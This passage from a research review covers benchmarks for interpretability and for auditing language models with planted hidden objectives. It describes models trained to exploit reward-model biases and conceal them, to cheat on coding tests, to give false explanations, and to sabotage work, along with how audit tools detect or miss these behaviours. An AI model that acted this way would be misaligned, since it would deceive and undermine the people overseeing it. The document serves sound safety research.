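MIB's second track tests how well methods can locate where a model stores a particular variable. When people add 17 and 25, for example, they carry a one to get 42. Suppose a method identifies part of Llama's activations as representing the carried one. While Llama computes 17 + 25, the evaluators replace that part with its value from a sum that needs no carrying, such as 12 + 31. If the method is right, Llama should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such interventions that produce the expected answer.

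The best of the original methods was distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the activation space so that a few of the new dimensions hold the variable. On the carried 1 in Llama's addition, it scored 54% on average across layers and 65% in the best layer. The failures are hard to interpret because nobody planted this variable. The method may have missed it, or Llama may add numbers without using it.

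SAE features did no better than plain neurons, meaning the original dimensions of the activations. Arad and colleagues report results for both, using the same selection method, on 12 combinations of model and variable. Neurons had the higher average score in all 12. For the variable representing the carried 1 in Llama, neurons scored 47% and SAE features 38%. This is a poor result for a tool meant to divide activations into more meaningful units, though the SAEs were trained without information about which variables would be tested.

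Competition entries also improved the scores on this track. One team added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search, which raised its average score for locating the variable for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. A simpler version did just as well on that task but scored 53% on the carried 1 in addition problems, no better than before. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can construct a variable that the model does not contain, and that the new methods need further checks to rule this out. Planting variables would allow such a check, because researchers could also test whether a method "finds" variables they had left out.

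### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

InterpBench is of little use for testing SAEs, because each model performs a single task and has few features to find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispense with the language model and generate artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Each activation is a weighted sum

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, cᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. On average, 34 features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test had varied how common the features were, and this benchmark adds relationships between them. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog" and "dog" under "animal", and a specific feature can be active only when the more general one is.

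The researchers measured whether each SAE feature was active at the same times as the true feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of activations that were correct with the share of true occurrences that the SAE detected. A perfect score is 1, and the best type of SAE reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information was present in the activations. SAEs are trained without labels, and these had only 4,096 features each. The researchers deliberately kept them small because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

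Good reconstruction again did not mean good feature recovery. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick features one at a time to account for whatever remains unexplained, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs learned to exploit the accidental overlaps, which made their reconstruction even better and their feature recovery even worse.

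Every feature in these activations is a straight direction by design. The SAEs' failures here therefore can't be attributed to concepts that aren't stored as straight directions, which is how defenders of SAEs sometimes explain failures on language models. The activations are still a simplification, and the researchers acknowledge that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

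Known features can also test the benchmarks that researchers use to choose between SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the standard collection, with 35 SAEs trained on the artificial activations. He compared three of its tests with how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones:

- **Sparse probing** checks whether a classifier can recognise a concept from just a few SAE features.
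- **Targeted probe perturbation** deletes features linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms the classifier for that category more than those for related ones.
- **Spurious correlation removal** starts with a biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It deletes the features linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

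The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the true quality of the SAEs. A reliable test would be close to +1.

| Test | Few features | More features | Most features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal (10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

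Spurious correlation removal gave worse SAEs higher scores when it deleted many features. Even when it deleted the standard 10 features, it ranked a perfect SAE that Chanin had built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation looks better at 500 features, but its correlation was even higher, at +0.71, when the categories were features that the SAEs were too small to be expected to learn, so it was probably measuring something other than feature recovery. Both tests also failed on a real language model, Gemma 2, where scores with 500 deleted features fell as the SAEs received more training.

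Sparse probing tracked true quality reasonably well, but almost every SAE scored above 99% on the simplest tasks, so those scores barely distinguished good SAEs from better ones. Chanin found that a newer version, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable test overall, though it was also poor at separating variants of the same type of SAE. He could not check the scores for written feature descriptions this way, because artificial features have no meaning to describe.

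## Can the tools uncover what a language model has been trained to hide?

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had four teams of researchers investigate a language model without knowing what its concealed objective was. Anthropic called this an auditing game. For the objective, it chose a flaw that ordinary training could plausibly produce.

Chat models usually learn from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chat model can learn to exploit them instead of helping its users. Anthropic planted this tendency in a model by training it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which described 52 such errors, or biases. For example, reward models supposedly gave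 higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to numbers with needless decimal places. Further training taught the model to act on most of the biases and to conceal why it did so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that looked for this objective found it.

Anthropic's researchers later made a public copy of the model using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that the copy also acted on five biases it had read about but never practised. It had therefore learned something more general than a list of habits. Automated questioning almost never got it to reveal the objective. Two ways of prompting it outside its role as an assistant, which had sometimes worked on the original model, failed on the copy.

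The team then examined the copy with an SAE trained on the ordinary Llama model. They picked out the 20 features most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One was active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding decimals, recommending films or urging the user to vote. It was also active on the documents about the Oxford study. But in the ordinary Llama model this feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry, so its usual meaning would not have pointed an auditor to reward models. The researchers also already knew the biases when they examined the list. They did not run a new auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

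### Replacing the teams with agents

Four teams are too few to show which tools affected the outcome, and a team that knows the answer cannot play again. In July 2025 Anthropic addressed both problems with investigator agents, language models that examine another model with a set of tools and report what they find. The agents start each attempt without knowledge of earlier ones, so researchers can run the game many times with and without a tool and compare the success rates.

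A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixated on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the training data were key to finding the objective. The scores may be too high, because Anthropic had used this test to develop the agents. The agents also made mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help people as much.

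The SAE's value in this game depended on its training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one that had never processed the documents about the Oxford study. The first SAE may have been a complicated way to search the training data for incriminating documents, and an auditor who has that data can search it directly.

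Their own tool describes activations in sentences. One language model turns an activation h into a description z, and another tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. Agents with this tool could find the root of the model's behaviour without its training data. SAEs trained on similarly general text did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias.

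A real audit would probably be harder. The team applied the tool at a layer where earlier work had found the relevant information, and descriptions from versions trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals. The tool's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so an auditor has to check them.

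### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single hidden objective cannot show whether it works in general, so AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter users, some make up citations about AI safety, and others quietly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in some models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and in others by training them on 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, half with a weaker method and half with a stronger one.

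The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the model under investigation, and the team usually gives it one more tool. It finishes with ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them is correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box tool that uses only the model's inputs and outputs, raised this to 58.0%. It gives the model the opening of a text, not formatted as a conversation, and lets the model continue it. A helper model writes up to 100 varied openings at a time. Without the helper, the technique was no better than chat, and the agent never tried it in two thirds of those runs.

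Much of this success came from models trained on documents, on which the tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model that has learned about its behaviour from documents is likely to write similar documents when it continues a text. On models trained on conversations, the gains were modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against confessing.

The team also tested five white-box tools, which use a model's internals. Three were SAEs, the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into the words they would predict, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The other two were forms of steering, which adds a vector to the activations to change what the model writes. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing. They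 made almost no difference on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and lowered success by almost 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

### Evidence that the agent fails to use

An agent can do worse with more information. Sheshadri and colleagues call the underlying problem a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool provides good evidence about a hidden behaviour but the agent still doesn't reach the right answer.

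In one model, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a user discussed specific laws. The agent identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE tool. The SAE tool listed features related to AI governance and to criticism of governments, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The features came from a fixed set of 50 prompts, so the same evidence was available in every run, but the agent reached the right answer in only half of them. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

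Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were clearly relevant. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. Someone who already knows about the cheating can easily recognise such a feature as evidence of it, but the agent had to infer the cheating from the feature.

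Tools can also mislead an agent or take up its time. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it did not have, and the agent pursued them. The agent's success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. In other runs, the agent could read summaries of conversations produced by Petri, Anthropic's automated program for testing model behaviour. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and in half of these runs the agent used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

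The team also discovered an accidental flaw from the models' output alone. After their first experiments, they had a language model check 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour. Some models kept writing after their answer was finished and invented the user's reply. An error in the data for the stronger training against confessing caused this. The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

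### Pando: would a better question have been enough?

In the AI regulation case, the SAE helped, but good prompting helped more. If researchers compare a white-box tool only with an agent that asks poor questions, they may credit the tool with a discovery that didn't require access to the model's internals. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder and introduces a benchmark to control for it.

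The test models are 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, trained to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. Each input has ten fields, and the rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. In one scenario, the model decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might be to do so when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

The team trained a third of the models to explain their decisions truthfully and another third to give false explanations based on unrelated fields, such as the user's trust score. The rest had no training in explanation. A tool adds nothing if it helps only in cases where the model would have explained itself truthfully if asked.

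Zhong and colleagues also express this as a limit on what any tool can add. Let D be the examples of the model's decisions, V its explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I measures how much information W adds about the decision beyond what D, V and X already provide. If this term is zero, even a perfect user of the tool gains nothing from it.

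In the experiments, one language model received ten random inputs, the decisions that the model under study made on them, and the output of one tool or none. It then wrote a rule for predicting the decisions. Another language model applied that rule to the other 90 inputs. The table gives the percentage of decisions predicted correctly.

| Added information | No explanation training | Truthful | False |
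|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the models was the best method when they explained themselves truthfully. When they didn't, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. Both score each field by how strongly it affects the difference between "yes" and "no", and relevance patching is the more refined of the two. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature, did not reliably help.

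Even the gain from gradients is modest. A simple program that made no use of the models' internals scored 77.1% on those without explanation training. It assumed only that the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. The gradient methods helped more with identifying the fields in the rule. On the same models, relevance patching raised the F1 score for the fields from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this advantage disappeared in the predictions, because a method can identify risk as a field in the rule without finding whether the threshold is 70 or 80.

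In the scenario about buying cars, whether a field belonged to the secret rule accounted for 56% of the variation in the relevance patching scores, beyond what the field's name and value explained. For the SAE methods and the logit lens, the figure was at most 2.3%. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field it was. A score can therefore reflect that the model has read the word "colour" without showing whether colour affects its decision.

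The SAEs came from a public collection for Gemma 2 and were not trained on the altered models, so they may have lacked features for the new rules. This fits the auditing game, where an SAE trained on the model's own documents helped but a more general one did not. Pando also uses a small model and clearly labelled fields, and the agents could not choose which inputs to test. But a coding agent that spent 25.5 hours on 78 attempts to improve the method gained only 1 to 2 points over relevance patching, so clumsy use of the tools is probably not the only reason for the weak results.

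### Does fine-tuning make planted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers create most of these models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, object that fine-tuning on a single topic leaves an artificially obvious trace. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

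δ = average(h_tuned − h_original)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but δ still revealed what the fine-tuning was about. For one model trained on false facts about baking, translating δ into words produced "culinary", and adding δ to the model's activations made it write about cakes in answer to unrelated requests.

In tests on 33 models with planted properties, an agent with information about the traces left by fine-tuning identified the broad aim of that fine-tuning in 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best agent that could only chat with them. The traces look like overfitting. Every training text shared a theme, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. Mixing in unrelated text removed most of the trace, but sometimes also weakened the planted belief. The broader kind of training that turns a language model into a chat assistant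 left little or no trace.

If natural flaws arise from broad training, a tool that detects traces of narrow training could do very well on planted models and fail on natural ones. The AuditBench results are consistent with this worry, since white-box tools helped mainly on models trained on documents about a single behaviour. But the worry does not excuse tools that failed on planted models, because it implies that those models were easier targets. Differences in training also affect black-box tools. For models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model put its bias into words and how well a black-box audit succeeded.

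Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on planted and natural behaviours. They train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while letting only a small share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more readily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their original model, although the team had selected ones that clearly showed their planted behaviour. It also worked on Qwen3.6-35B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. When 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model showed this behaviour at 64% of the level it reached when all of them could. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which the model was not known to do. This difference may instead be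 because those two behaviours are harder to teach. The method also requires an auditor to suspect a behaviour before testing for it.

### Including models with nothing to find

AuditBench provides little evidence about how often a tool reports flaws that do not exist. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the scoring does not penalise the agent for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right.

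False alarms are a problem for one of the most successful tools. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known behaviours to train a small set of additional weights that make a model describe what it has learned. On the original version of AuditBench, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool and 53% with the next best. On the public copy of the auditing-game model, the tool revealed 16 of the 52 biases, but never the objective behind them. When the researchers added the weights to the ordinary Llama model, however, it often reported behaviours from the tool's training examples.

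Anthropic tested its own audits in January 2026 and included models without a planted flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage the company's internal work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The other two also had extra training but were benign. They ran Petri on all five, and a researcher who did not know which were which had two hours to study the results.

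The researcher classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each benign model one below 50%. Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Petri had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was hard to spot among thousands of conversations, many showing milder misbehaviour. The researcher found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

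This result depended on the two benign models, which also behaved worse than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. One of them gave a clearly false report when it was supposed to be monitoring another system. If the auditor had compared each model only with the released version, all three saboteurs would have stood out, but so would both benign models. The auditor therefore had to distinguish sabotage from the side effects of extra training, which a benchmark made up entirely of flawed models cannot test.

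This audit relied on what the models did and wrote, not on their activations. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and in one test a saboteur wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic".
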